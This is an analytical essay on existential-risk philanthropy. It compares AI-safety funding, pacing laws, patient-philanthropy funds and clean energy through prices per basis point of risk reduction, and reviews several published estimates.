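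Britain has more money for related work, in a package of about £600 million ($800 million) set out in October 2026. Reuters' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026) reports that the largest share will go to biosecurity. The AI Security Institute will get an extra £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. At $100 million per basis point, the extra money would have to remove 1.6 basis points, which is a modest target if the institute's tests of new models ever stop a dangerous release. But according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), the wider plan is also meant to help British AI companies grow, so the government may not want to fund work that would delay AI much.

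### Is $1 billion enough?

The OpenAI Foundation could pay for far more. It was America's largest charity at the end of 2025, with $167 billion in assets, and gave away about $41 million that year. In 2026 OpenAI announced that the Foundation would invest at least $1 billion over the following year in life sciences, jobs, AI resilience and community programmes. TMTPost (2026) reported that by December the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million.

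Little of this is specifically for AI safety. Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, covering biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. Even if all $130 million went to model safety, it would pay only 65 of the 5,000 researchers for a year.

*$1 billion is not enough*, a forum post by Davidmanheim (2026), argues that the Foundation should give away tens of billions of dollars a year. If OpenAI keeps growing, the Foundation can afford it. If OpenAI builds AI that transforms the world, the money will matter less afterwards. If the company's value is about to collapse, the Foundation should sell shares while their price is still high. Davidmanheim also points out that an ordinary endowment as large as the Foundation's would have to pay out 5% a year, or more than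 $7 billion.

Tobias Häberli replied that giving away billions well is very hard, especially for a new foundation. Coefficient Giving took from 2014 to mid-2025 to direct its first $4 billion or so, and 2025 was the first year it directed more than $1 billion. Davidmanheim answered that the Foundation could give through GiveWell, GiveDirectly and Coefficient Giving while it hired its own staff.

His answer is reasonable, but it undermines the idea that spare billions should go to AI safety. When asked where the Foundation could place so much money, he mostly suggested global health and cash transfers. He thinks the Foundation should demand that OpenAI work on alignment but shouldn't have to fund it separately. That would be enough only if OpenAI does more safety work than its commercial interests require. Zaremba, who writes for the Foundation, wants independent institutions to test models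 and says the field needs more than the companies' own spending. The Foundation's position seems stronger, although its grants so far are small compared with its wealth.

### Whose cost counts when companies slow down

Companies could also delay AI themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, outlined a law for the leading AI companies. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and make companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. Later that month, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*,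 November 2026).

A wait of 60 to 90 days could gain more time than the donor got for $11.25 billion, and the companies and their customers would pay almost all of the cost instead of donors. Davidmanheim says that OpenAI's revenue has been tripling every year. If a rule delayed all of such a company's growth by 75 days, its revenue at any later date would be about a fifth lower, so a company that had expected $50 billion in a year would get about $40 billion. This probably overstates the cost of Amodei's rule, since a company could keep selling a model while it waited to use it for research.

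Suppose that a pacing law would cost companies and customers $50 billion in total and reduce risk by 100 basis points, and that a $20 million campaign would raise the chance of passing it by one percentage point. On average, the campaign would reduce risk by one basis point, at a cost of $20 million to donors and $500 million to companies and customers. The cost per basis point is therefore $20 million if only donors' money counts, or $520 million if everyone's does.

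A donor who cares about everyone should count the $500 million, but not dollar for dollar. Coefficient Giving expects a dollar of its grants to do about 1,000 times as much good as a dollar given to an average American. On that scale, $500 million lost by average Americans matters about as much as $500,000 of grant money, which hardly changes the price. But any money that would have gone to equally good grants has to count in full. If a tenth of the $500 million would have gone to such grants, the price would rise to about $70 million. AI wealth now funds much of the work on AI risk, so the share could be larger than a tenth.

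A government should count the law's full $50 billion cost, but judge it by its own funding bar, which is much looser than a donor's. If it values a life at $9 million, one basis point of extinction risk across 340 million Americans is worth about $306 billion. The law would then be worth its cost if it removed a sixth of a basis point. A government that counts everyone's costs would be making a mistake if it rejected the law for costing more than a donor's $100 million per basis point.

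All of this assumes that companies obey the law and that rivals abroad don't overtake them. A company that slows down alone may only lose its lead to a less careful one. Amodei's plan also faces political resistance. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that benefit the companies they are supposed to restrain.

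Altman and Brockman's plan needs a measure of ability that rivals can check. They suggest perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Even a perfect measure of ability would not show whether the safeguards were adequate.

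### A fallback for very rich donors

The best argument for using one of these efforts as a baseline is that they are large and aimed at the risk many people in the field rank highest. A donor with an extra $10 billion a year could not spend it all on asteroid surveys, emergency food research or training fellowships. On the figures above, hiring researchers away from AI companies would be more than 20 times as good per dollar as Cotra's pathogen programme, if the delay has any value.

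But Young wanted a baseline that most people could see was helping, and few would see paying researchers $2 million a year to do nothing as helpful. Donors who doubt that AI is dangerous would think the money was wasted, and those who expect AI to cure diseases might think the delay did harm. Hiring away researchers would also be a poor yardstick because the cost depends on their pay and on how fast AI is advancing, both of which can change greatly within a year.

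A pacing law can't serve as a fallback because a donor can fund one campaign, or perhaps ten, but each extra billion won't keep producing more legislation. A state programme could absorb the money, but only if governments agree to set it up.

A donor could at least try hiring researchers on a small scale. With $100 million, a donor could offer 50 researchers a year's pay, then record how many accepted and how many of the vacated posts the companies had filled six months later. This would test the replacement problem, but it would not measure what a day of delay is worth.

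The source of the money could be a bigger obstacle than the lack of evidence. If slowing AI cut the value of the OpenAI Foundation's assets by a tenth, the foundation would lose $16.7 billion, more than the yearly cost of hiring the 5,000 researchers. As such an effort succeeded, the funders best able to pay for it would have less money to continue it.

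## Invested funds and clean energy: money that can always be placed

A donor who finds nothing worth funding this year can invest the money and look again next year. Investing $1 billion takes hardly more work than investing $1,000, and it requires no mentors, mines or legislation. One of the two highest-rated answers to Young's question was therefore the Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests donations to spend later. Young had posted that answer himself as a placeholder.

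The fund belongs to Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* reports that it began with $1 million. It now has about $3.2 million in a low-cost global index fund. Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund* calls it "an emergency fund for humanity", to be spent when an exceptional opportunity appears, which could take years, decades or even centuries. Until then, the managers make one small grant a year to stay in practice. In September 2025 they gave $5,393, about 0.17% of the fund, to METR, an organisation that measures how fast AI is improving.

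### Cash for people who are not here yet

Larks, who had once reviewed existential-risk charities, told Young that saving was the obvious counterpart to cash transfers. GiveDirectly gives resources to people alive now and lets them decide how to use them. Saving does the same for people alive later, and the investment slightly speeds up economic growth. Larks called saving "not a great option", but thought the same of GiveDirectly.

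The analogy leaves out the recipients' poverty, which is what makes cash transfers so effective. People in 20 years will probably be richer than people today. If the average American's income grows by 2% a year, a dollar invested at 5% and given to an average American in 20 years does about 1.8 times as much good as a dollar given to one now. On Open Philanthropy's scale, a dollar given now to someone in a very poor village does about 100 times as much good as a dollar given now to an average American.

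The Patient Philanthropy Fund has a better case because its managers intend to spend the money on reducing risk, rather than simply hand it to whoever is alive. But that makes the fund less like cash transfers. Young thought it would let the people affected make their own decisions, as GiveDirectly does, but a committee will decide for them. He also admitted that the fund "kicks the can down the road", and another commenter pointed out that nobody yet knew whether it would spend its money well.

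### What $1 million becomes

If $1 million grows by 5% a year after inflation, it will be worth $2.65 million in 20 years. But in any of those years, the money might become useless for its purpose because a catastrophe happens first, the danger passes, a government taxes the fund heavily, or new trustees spend it on something else. The table shows how much useful money a donor should expect to have after 20 years.

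| Chance per year of losing the money's use | Chance it is still useful after 20 years | Expected useful money |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | $2.65 million |
| 1% | 82% | $2.17 million |
| 2% | 67% | $1.77 million |
| 5% | 36% | $0.95 million |
| 10% | 12% | $0.32 million |

If a dollar will buy as much safety in 20 years as it does now, saving the $1 million beats spending it today as long as the yearly chance of loss stays below about 4.8%. If the price of reducing risk instead rises by 3% a year because other donors have taken the cheap opportunities, the limit falls to 1.9%. If the price stays the same but 20 years of research lets the donor choose grants that are three times as good, the limit rises to almost 10%.

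### Money pits

In a 2021 80,000 Hours interview with Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, Wiblin suggested green energy as a "money pit", a project that could absorb enormous sums. Karnofsky agreed that climate change was one, and added monitoring for new pathogens, research on vaccines and drugs, and AI research that needs a lot of computing power.

He was in no hurry to fill any of them. If the foundation found a money pit in 30 years, it could fill it then, with more money, provided it was not "too late for everything". He thought waiting 20 years would be fine but waiting 100 was very unlikely to be a good idea, and he did not endorse holding money more or less forever. In the meantime, the foundation would study basic questions, such as how likely AI systems are to pursue goals their makers didn't intend, and help new fields grow so that there would be more good projects to fund later.

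Wiblin asked what would happen if the most important moment in history passed while the money was still in the bank. Karnofsky said this would be very regrettable, but that holding the money could still have been the right bet. Suppose that $1 billion spent on pathogens now would remove one basis point of risk, and that the same money spent on AI at a crucial time would remove five. If there is a 30% chance that the foundation recognises the crucial time and can use the money, waiting removes 1.5 basis points on average, so it is the better choice despite a 70% chance of achieving nothing.

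MacAskill had given similar advice in 2020. In a conference session, *Q&A with Will MacAskill*, he said a small donor should expect to wait most of the time and then "pounce and invest everything". He thought this century might be unusually important, but a donor has to decide whether this particular year is unusually important.

### If advanced AI comes first

Recent forecasts of AI progress make a 20-year wait look much riskier. In the AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect that in 2027 an AI company will probably be able to replace the best human researchers with AI, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

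*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports a slower forecast. The question was when most of the institute's panel would agree that AI could outperform a strong professional (one at the 90th percentile) in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100 and, if it does, a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

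The assumption least favorable to saving is that money for AI safety becomes worthless once such systems exist. Under that assumption, the experts' figures imply that a donor who waits until 2046 has roughly a one in three chance of giving too late. That risk is about 2% a year, as in the third row of the table, so saving is still the better choice. On the AI Futures Project's figures, waiting only until the end of 2027 reduces the expected useful value of $1 million to between $370,000 and $680,000.

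The donor can decide against waiting without being sure which forecast is right. If one forecast implies a 50% chance of being too late within about a year and the other implies 2%, a 6% weight on the first is enough to make waiting worse in expectation than giving now, unless better grants will be available later.

There is good reason to give the shorter forecast far more weight than that. The panel answered in April and May 2026, and some of its expectations were out of date almost at once. The median expert predicted that by the end of the year the best AI model would complete, 80% of the time, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. On 8 May METR reported a model that had already reached 3.1 hours. METR later estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as the historical rate, mostly because of AI, and this was the main evidence that changed the minds of Lifland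 and colleagues. The Patient Philanthropy Fund had given its small practice grant to METR, whose work now provides the strongest case against waiting to spend.

The forecast could change again. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was less than 4% under even the fastest version of their model.

Short timelines are a weaker argument against waiting one year than against waiting 20. Karnofsky wanted to wait because he lacked good projects, and hurrying doesn't produce them. Suppose the best project left today costs $800 million per basis point of risk removed, and a crisis next year would offer one at $100 million. The donor should hold the money even with a 50% chance of being too late, because it would still remove about four times as much risk on average.

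Money may also buy more safety research as AI improves. Karnofsky expected the distinction between capital and labour to disappear at some point, so a shortage of people would no longer limit funders. A donor could then pay for a thousand AI systems to do research without having to find mentors for them. If that happens before the most dangerous systems arrive, the best time to spend could last a few months, and a donor would need to notice it and pay out within weeks.

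Unlike a fund built to last for centuries, an emergency fund for those months would need someone with the authority to spend nearly all of it quickly, and it probably shouldn't keep everything in shares. In early 2020, global share prices fell by about a third in five weeks, just as the pandemic was spreading.

### Counting carbon

In the same 2020 session, MacAskill said he had started to see work on climate change as "the GiveDirectly of longtermist interventions". His reasons, given in *Q&A with Will MacAskill*, were that clean energy technologies would be good in many possible futures and that the evidence for this was much better than for most other longtermist work. He also thought climate change could make other disasters more likely, for example by contributing to wars, and might slow economic growth for a very long time. In his view, saying it isn't an existential risk is a bit like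 saying that failing to exercise isn't a risk of death.

Clean energy is attractive partly because donors can estimate the carbon it avoids. If a solar farm produces 100,000 megawatt-hours a year and replaces coal power, it avoids roughly 100,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and anyone with access to the meter can check the output. Donors still have to ask whether somebody would have built the farm anyway, but that is easier to investigate than whether a fellowship made AI safer.

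Clean energy can also absorb almost any sum. The world invests more than $2 trillion a year in it (Hausfather, 2026, *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*), so another $1 billion would add about 0.05%. But the most promising climate grants are for neglected technologies and policies, which can absorb much less money. Founders Pledge's *Climate Fund Impact Report 2025* (2025) reports about $40 million of investment that year and plans for at least as much in 2026. A donor with billions would soon be paying for ordinary solar farms and power lines, many of which companies would build without help.

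Larks objected to MacAskill's comparison in his replies to Young. He said that GiveDirectly does a little good in most possible worlds, whereas the climate scenarios that worry longtermists are unlikely extremes. He also thought that some climate proposals, such as banning all air travel, would do far more harm than good. The second objection doesn't apply to clean energy, which is what MacAskill had praised. The first is stronger, and more so now that the extremes look less likely.

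The highest emissions scenarios in the last three rounds of climate modelling led to 4.6–4.9°C of warming by 2100. Hausfather explains that in the new round, the highest scenario leads to 3.3°C (range 2.6–4.4°C) and current policies lead to 2.9°C. The scenarios' designers dropped the old worst case as implausible, partly because renewable energy had become cheap. Only about 0.7°C of the 1.7°C gap between the old worst case and current policies reflects real progress, since the old worst case was never very likely. *Summary of John Halstead's Book-Length Report on Existential Risks From Climate Change* puts the chance of more than 6°C by 2100 on current policies at well below 1%, though it mentions a dissenter who trusts the climate models less. Warming would continue after 2100, with a one in four chance of passing 4°C by 2150 on current policies.

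### From tonnes to basis points

The link between carbon dioxide emissions and temperature is fairly well understood. In the new scenarios, the world emits about 2.8 trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide between 2024 and 2100 under current policies, and about 0.7 trillion if it cuts emissions rapidly. Warming by 2100 differs by 1.1°C between the two, or about half a degree per trillion tonnes avoided. There is no agreed way to estimate how much half a degree changes existential risk, so the table shows the price per basis point for three guesses about the risk and three costs per tonne.

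| Risk removed by half a degree less warming | At $10 per tonne | At $1 per tonne | At $0.10 per tonne |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 basis point | $10 trillion | $1 trillion | $100 billion |
| 10 basis points | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $10 billion |
| 100 basis points | $100 billion | $10 billion | $1 billion |

Only three of the nine prices are lower than the $20 billion that Cotra estimated for pathogen research, and all nine are far above the $100 million that Linchuan Zhang was comfortable paying. The highest price is 10,000 times the lowest. With better carbon accounting, a donor would know which column to use, but the choice of row depends on how likely a hotter world is to collapse and never recover.

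Even a single exchange rate would not be enough, because a tonne matters more in a world that is already very hot. Two programmes might each avoid 100 million tonnes on average. The first avoids that amount whatever happens. The second develops a technology that people will need only if climate policy fails. There is a 10% chance of that, and the technology would then avoid a billion tonnes. If a tonne avoided in the hotter world removes 20 times as much risk as one avoided in the milder world, the second programme removes about seven times as much risk as the first, though a donor who counted only tonnes would rate them equal.

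The benefits of clean energy also come late. On current policies, warming passes 2°C around 2050 and 3°C around 2110. Even the slower panel's figures imply a 40% chance that by 2050 AI will outperform strong professionals across office work, and such AI could greatly change the climate or humanity's prospects. A saver faces the same uncertainty but can change plans as they learn more, while someone who has paid for a solar farm can't turn it back into money for AI safety.

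### Better than keeping the money?

A funder can use either option as a fallback without knowing its price per basis point. If $40 million is left over in December, the funder can invest it that afternoon. When a laboratory asks for $2 million in January, the funder only has to judge whether the project is better than keeping the money, which may be easy if the project is very good or very bad.

If ten laboratories apply and all ten projects seem better than saving the money, the funder still needs a way to compare them. Saving can't serve as the unit of comparison, because a saved dollar is worth whatever it eventually buys. To call a project "three times as good as saving", the funder would first have to estimate the value of a grant that nobody has proposed yet.

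Clean energy spending can be measured in carbon avoided. Climate donors can use this unit to compare a solar programme with a geothermal one, at least if both would help in the same kinds of future, but they can't use it to compare either with a stockpile of respirators, which avoids no carbon.

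## A price in place of a programme: dollars per basis point

Existential-risk funders could agree on a price per basis point of risk reduction instead of a reference programme. GiveWell did something similar in 2025, when it stopped comparing charities with GiveDirectly's programme and adopted a fixed value. With an agreed price of, say, $100 million per basis point, a funder could compare respirators with research fellowships without making either the standard.

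Researchers could also use a price to decide which subjects to leave alone, which is partly why Linchuan Zhang asked for one in *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%* (2021). Toby Ord puts the existential risk from asteroids this century at about 1 in a million, or 0.01 basis points, and the risk from climate change at 1 in 1,000, or 10 basis points. At $100 million per basis point, removing all the asteroid risk would be worth $1 million and removing all the climate risk $1 billion. A research group could then skip a $50 million asteroid project unless there were other reasons to pursue it.

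### What people said they would pay

Zhang asked how much a funder like Open Philanthropy should be willing to pay for one basis point. The table shows the main answers and Cotra's figure, which Zhang added himself.

| Who | Price per basis point | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Zach Stein-Perlman | $25 million to $50 million | The trade he would hesitate to make in either direction |
| William Kiely | $34 million to $340 million | A guess that the Long-Term Future Fund is 10 to 100 times as good as global health grants |
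| Simon Skade | $154 million | A guess at how much risk would rise if funders lost $2 billion |
| Linchuan Zhang | $100 million to $1 billion | A project that people had recently begun to think worth funding |
| Oliver Habryka | $1 billion | A "very rough gut estimate" |
| Khorton | $3.5 billion | 700,000 present lives at $5,000 each |
| Ajeya Cotra | $20 billion | A deliberately high price, based on pathogen research |
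| NunoSempere | $70 billion to $100 trillion | The value of present and future lives at various discount rates |

Zhang's answer depended on the kind of grant. He would pay $100 million per basis point if the estimate behind the grant was solid, and leaned towards paying $300 million if the grant could not wait. At $1 billion he would fund only research and early work, and well above $10 billion he would refuse. He started from an unnamed project on which opinion had moved from "no" to "yes" in a few years without much new information, so he took its price to be close to the funding threshold.

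Skade supposed that funders had $50 billion and that existential risk over the next 100 years was 10%. He guessed that the risk would be 10.13% if they lost $2 billion and 17% if they lost everything. The last $2 billion therefore reduces risk by 13 basis points at $154 million each, while the whole $50 billion reduces it by 700 at an average of $71 million each. The inputs are guesses, but the method does estimate the effect of additional money.

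Stein-Perlman started at $50 million, which he felt comfortable saying could buy a basis point if spent well. He then asked himself whether he would take $100 million from existing work for one basis point, and found he would not. He lowered his answer to $25 million and suspected that other people's first answers were too high for the same reason.

SoGive later collected eight people's central estimates, found a median of $1 billion, and proposed the equivalent, £750 million, as a tentative standard. It thought anything from $100 million to $5.17 billion could be reasonable. One commenter on the proposal thought that work to slow AI down could easily cost as little as $1 million per basis point. The eight people were not all estimating the same thing. NunoSempere's figures were mostly about what lives are worth, and Cotra's was a cautious upper limit on the price, since she expected other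 work to be cheaper. Without those two, the median falls to between about $230 million and $580 million, depending on which end of Zhang's range one uses.

In September 2022 Zhang added a note calling his numbers "relatively off-the-cuff and very not robust" and warning of an information cascade, in which people repeat one guess until it looks like the view of many. According to NunoSempere, Thomas Kwa did build on Zhang's answer, working backwards from it to derive a private list of prices for the whole movement's work. By the time he added the note, Zhang also thought the true cost was more likely to be above his figures than below them. He still favoured caution, because he thought paying too much did more harm than paying too little.

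### Headphones and basis points

NunoSempere once estimated that good headphones were worth between $6,000 and $100,000 to him, because they did so much for his mood and his work. He would probably have paid $6,000 if he had to. But excellent headphones cost less than $500, so paying $6,000 would have been foolish.

He thinks people make this mistake with existential risk by confusing three questions. The table gives an answer to each for a one-basis-point reduction in risk, counting only people alive today, 800,000 of whom it saves in expectation.

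| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What is a basis point worth? | 32.5 more years per life, at $50,000 to $100,000 a year | $1.3 trillion to $2.6 trillion |
| At what price is it as good as global health work? | $5,000 per life | $4 billion |
| What does the cheapest available one cost? | Compare real projects | Perhaps $100 million |

A donor choosing between malaria nets and existential risk needs the $4 billion figure. Once a donor has settled on existential risk, they should look for the cheapest basis point available, regardless of how much it would be worth paying in principle. NunoSempere suspects that confusing these two prices has made longtermist projects seem better value than they are.

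The distinction also explains why most of the answers SoGive (2021) collected were below £4 billion per basis point. That figure follows from SoGive's standard for an excellent charity, £5,000 per life saved, counting present lives alone. SoGive supposed that people had marked their figures down for uncertainty, but a simpler explanation is that many of them were estimating what a basis point costs.

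A commenter asked why SoGive did not keep its standard consistent with the £5,000. SoGive's researcher replied that this would be right for comparing causes, but that a donor with a separate budget for existential risk needs a price suited to that budget. This seems correct, and it means that no single number can be used both to compare causes and to spend a separate budget.

### A lower and an upper limit

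NunoSempere derives his lower limit from the idea that spending all of funders' money to eliminate existential risk would be a good outcome. He estimates their funds at $3 billion to $15 billion and the risk at 7% to 30% over roughly the next century. The geometric midpoints are $6.7 billion and 14.5%, or 1,450 basis points, which gives $4.6 million per basis point. His simulation gives an average of $5.4 million and a range of $1.5 million to $13.2 million. He thinks funders should eagerly accept any project that costs less than this per basis point.

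Suppose funders with $6.7 billion will pay at most $2 million per basis point of existential risk removed. Even if they could remove all 1,450 basis points at that price, they would spend only $2.9 billion and have $3.8 billion left with no more risk to reduce. To use all their money on this problem, they must be willing to pay at least $4.6 million per basis point. That minimum rises as they get richer. If a tenth of the OpenAI Foundation's $167 billion also went to reducing existential risk, the minimum would be about $16 million.

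For the upper limit, he imagines a "mega Manhattan project" that employs 10 million to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and cuts the risk from 100% to zero. At the geometric midpoints, 32 million people work for 16 years at $63,000 a year, which costs about $32 trillion. That is roughly $3 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points, with a range of $400 million to $23 billion. He argues that a donor should reject any project that costs more than this per basis point, because even all of humanity could not scale it up enough to solve the problem.

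He admits that a limit on what humanity can do does not strictly bind one small donor. The assumption that the risk starts at 100% is a bigger weakness. If the same effort started from his own midpoint of 14.5%, it would remove only 1,450 basis points, at about $22 billion each. Cotra's pathogen programme fails the $3 billion limit but would pass a $22 billion one.

The two limits differ by a factor of more than 500, and nearly everyone who estimated a cost gave a figure between them. NunoSempere therefore needs his middle bar, the estimate for training AI safety researchers, to decide most real cases.

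### Ten ways to estimate value

NunoSempere chose these limits after reviewing ten methods that a funder might use.

| Method | Can funders use it? | Main problem | Does he recommend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised trials | No | There are no spare worlds | No |
| Shapley values | No | They need even more spare worlds | No |
| Natural experiments | Rarely | Most projects are too small | No |
| Direct estimates of risk removed | With effort | Very speculative | Maybe |
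| Relative values | Yes | Slow, and hard for outsiders to check | Maybe |
| Intermediate outcomes | Yes | Someone must still compare papers with laws | Yes |
| Sanity checks and limits | Yes | They settle only clear cases | Yes |
| Other funders' choices | Yes | Those funders may have different beliefs or constraints | Not really |
| Expert intuition | Yes | It depends on one person's judgement | In moderation |
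| Scoring rubrics | Yes | Twice the score is not twice the value | No |

Shapley values are a way to share credit. Suppose two charities each spend $50 million on a campaign for a law that removes one basis point of risk, and the campaign would have failed if either had stayed out. Each can truthfully claim that its $50 million made the difference, so each reports a price of $50 million per basis point, although the law cost $100 million. A Shapley value averages what each charity adds over every order in which the two could have joined. Each gets half the credit, so the price is the correct $100 million per basis point. NunoSempere suggests approximating this by marking down a project's impact when it depends on many other people. A funder who collected charities' own estimates without this adjustment would get prices that are too low.

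Relative values come from asking several people how many times as valuable one project is as another, then placing all the projects on one scale. This method avoids basis points, but it only records people's opinions, without giving any reason to believe those opinions are right.

### If only people alive today count

Most of the value that longtermists see in preventing extinction comes from people who do not exist yet. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* (Lewis, 2018) estimates the loss to existing people alone. With 7.6 billion people, an average age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5, each person would lose an average of 32.5 years, or 247 billion life-years in total.

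He assumed a 1% risk of extinction over the century, and that spending $1 billion every year would bring it down to 0.99%. That is a pessimistic $100 billion per basis point. His simulation gave an average cost of $9,200 per life-year, with a range of $1,500 to $26,000. His expected benefit of 330,000 life-years per $1 billion implies about $3,000 per life-year, so he too probably averaged the cost per life-year across runs. Both figures are lower than what rich countries pay per life-year for healthcare, but higher than what the best global health charities pay.

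His estimate of about 25 million life-years per basis point also gives a break-even price. GiveWell's top charities save a life for $3,000 to $5,500, and if a child then lives another 60 years, each life-year costs $50 to $92. A basis point would match that if it cost about $1.2 billion to $2.3 billion. A donor who cares only about people alive now should fund existential-risk reduction if a basis point costs $100 million, and malaria nets if it costs $20 billion.

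A commenter on *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* doubted that cheap opportunities to reduce existential risk would last. The commenter thought the first $1 billion was probably very cost-effective, but that tens of billions more are likely to follow, with returns 10 to 100 times lower. If early donors paid $20 million per basis point, later ones would pay $200 million to $2 billion, and bed nets could then be more cost-effective.

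Other assumptions change the break-even price too. Lewis left out disasters that kill hundreds of millions of people but not everyone, and one reader thought that including them might make existential-risk work ten times as valuable. If extinction is likely within five years, a child saved from malaria may gain five years instead of 40, so health charities do an eighth as much good and existential-risk spending compares better. For people who count future suffering but not future happiness, human survival could be bad, and a basis point of risk reduction would have negative value.

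Counting every possible future person can make the value of a one-basis-point reduction in existential risk too high to use as a bar. SoGive's highest figure was £2.5 × 10⁵⁵ per basis point, while all the money in the world comes to perhaps £10¹⁴, so a bar set at that level would not rule anything out.

### If the danger does not pass

The value of future people also depends on whether humanity survives long enough for them to be born. Thorstad's *High risk, low reward* begins with a simple model in which every century has the same value, v, and the same risk of extinction, r. Humanity's chance of surviving one century is 1 − r, its chance of surviving two is (1 − r)², and so on. Multiplying each chance by v and adding the results gives the future an expected value of v(1 − r)/r. That is 4v if the risk is 20% per century and 999v if it is 0.1%.

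Removing a small amount of risk, f, from this century raises humanity's chance of surviving it by f. By surviving, humanity gains this century plus the expected future, which together are worth v/r, so the reduction is worth fv/r. The table applies this formula to one basis point, assuming 10 billion lives per century.

| Risk in every century | Lives saved by one basis point | Price that matches $5,000 per life |
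|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 million | $25 billion |
| 2% | 50 million | $250 billion |
| 0.2% | 500 million | $2.5 trillion |

As with the asteroid surveys, a basis point is worth less in a more dangerous world, unless the danger is temporary. In Thorstad's example of a temporary danger, the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and 0.1% per century after that. Removing a tenth of this century's risk, or 200 basis points, is then worth 16 centuries. (The paper's text has 160, but its table and formula give 16.) If the risk stayed at 20% per century forever, the same reduction would be worth a tenth of a century.

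This works only if the dangerous period is short. If it lasts 20 centuries, humanity has only about a 1% chance of reaching the safe period, and the same reduction is worth 0.4 centuries.

Thorstad doubts that the danger will end so soon. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but he finds little detail on how this would happen or why it would cut the risk so much. He takes more seriously Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic argument that richer societies will spend more on safety, as they have on reducing pollution. But he objects that Aschenbrenner attributes risk to consumption, when most of it seems to come from new technology, and assumes that societies spend their money in the best way. Thorstad sets aside the possibility that advanced AI could itself end the danger, which is a large omission for a funder who worries mainly about AI.

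A donor choosing between two projects that both reduce extinction risk this century can ignore all of this, because a change in the value of a basis point affects both equally, but it matters if one project's effects last longer. With a risk of 20% per century, reducing it by a tenth in every century is worth 0.56 centuries, more than five times as much as doing so only in this one. A price per basis point of risk this century would not reflect that difference.

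### Twelve invented projects

Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities asked in 2023 whether existential-risk work could beat global health and animal welfare work if she counted only people who live in the next 120 to 180 years. She had no measured results, so she invented twelve projects costing $100 million each and varied how likely they were to have any effect, how likely that effect was to be good, and how large it was. The table shows seven of them, with her results converted into prices.

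| Project | Chance of any effect | Chance that an effect is good | Price per basis point | Healthy life-years per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 55% | $5 billion | 13 |
| 3 | 90% | 55% | $1.3 billion | 88 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | $630 million | 188 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | $140 million | 844 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | $145 million | 806 |
| 10 | 90% | 90% | $14 million | 8,525 |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | $1.8 million | 67,125 |

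Malaria nets score 19 on the same scale. Existential-risk work breaks even with them at about $6 billion per basis point and is ten times as good at about $670 million. The break-even price is higher than the one from Lewis's figures, partly because Duffy also counts the next few generations and smaller catastrophes.

The comparison with animals depends on how much a hen matters. Campaigns to get hens out of cages score 1,132 if Duffy uses Rethink Priorities' estimates of animals' capacity for welfare, and 73 if she uses much lower ones. At 1,132, the campaigns beat every existential-risk project she considers at all plausible, but at 73 even project 3 does slightly better.

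Duffy calls projects 10 and 11 implausible, along with another that costs about $18 million per basis point. If she is right, several proposed prices are far too low. Stein-Perlman's $25 million is close to the range she calls implausible, and Denkenberger and Sandberg's figures for emergency food, $210,000 to $760,000, are well below even project 11's cost. Their basis points include every kind of loss to humanity's future, not just existential catastrophe, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, Duffy's judgement rests largely on what other researchers have thought possible, so it isn't independent evidence.

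Projects 7 and 9 have nearly the same price. Project 7 has an 81% chance of reducing the risk a little. Project 9 has an 11% chance of reducing it a lot, a 9% chance of increasing it, and an 80% chance of doing nothing. A donor who maximises expected benefit should hardly care which one they fund, but Duffy found that the choice matters more to donors with other attitudes to risk.

- Some donors want their own money to make a real difference and especially dislike doing harm. Even a slight aversion of this kind makes project 9, and every other project with a 45% chance that any effect is bad, worse than doing nothing. Project 7 survives a moderate amount, though it loses much of its lead over nets.
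- Other donors are satisfied if they lower the probability of a catastrophe, whether or not one would have happened, but still dislike raising it. They should value project 7 highly and mark project 9 down.
- Donors who mainly want to avoid the worst outcomes for the world should give existential-risk work more weight than before, compared with nets or hens.

The case for avoiding project 9 is weaker for a large funder. If harm, when it happens, is about half the size of the benefit, a funder who backed 100 independent projects like this one would have roughly a 95% chance of reducing the risk overall. A small donor who refuses to take part in such a portfolio avoids funding a harmful project, but probably leaves the world less safe.

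### What a government should pay

Governments already put a price on small reductions in the risk of death. If 10,000 people would each pay $700 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $7 million to save one life on average. Economists call that $7 million the value of a statistical life. In *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley use this value to argue that the United States should spend far more on preventing nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters, even if future generations count for nothing.

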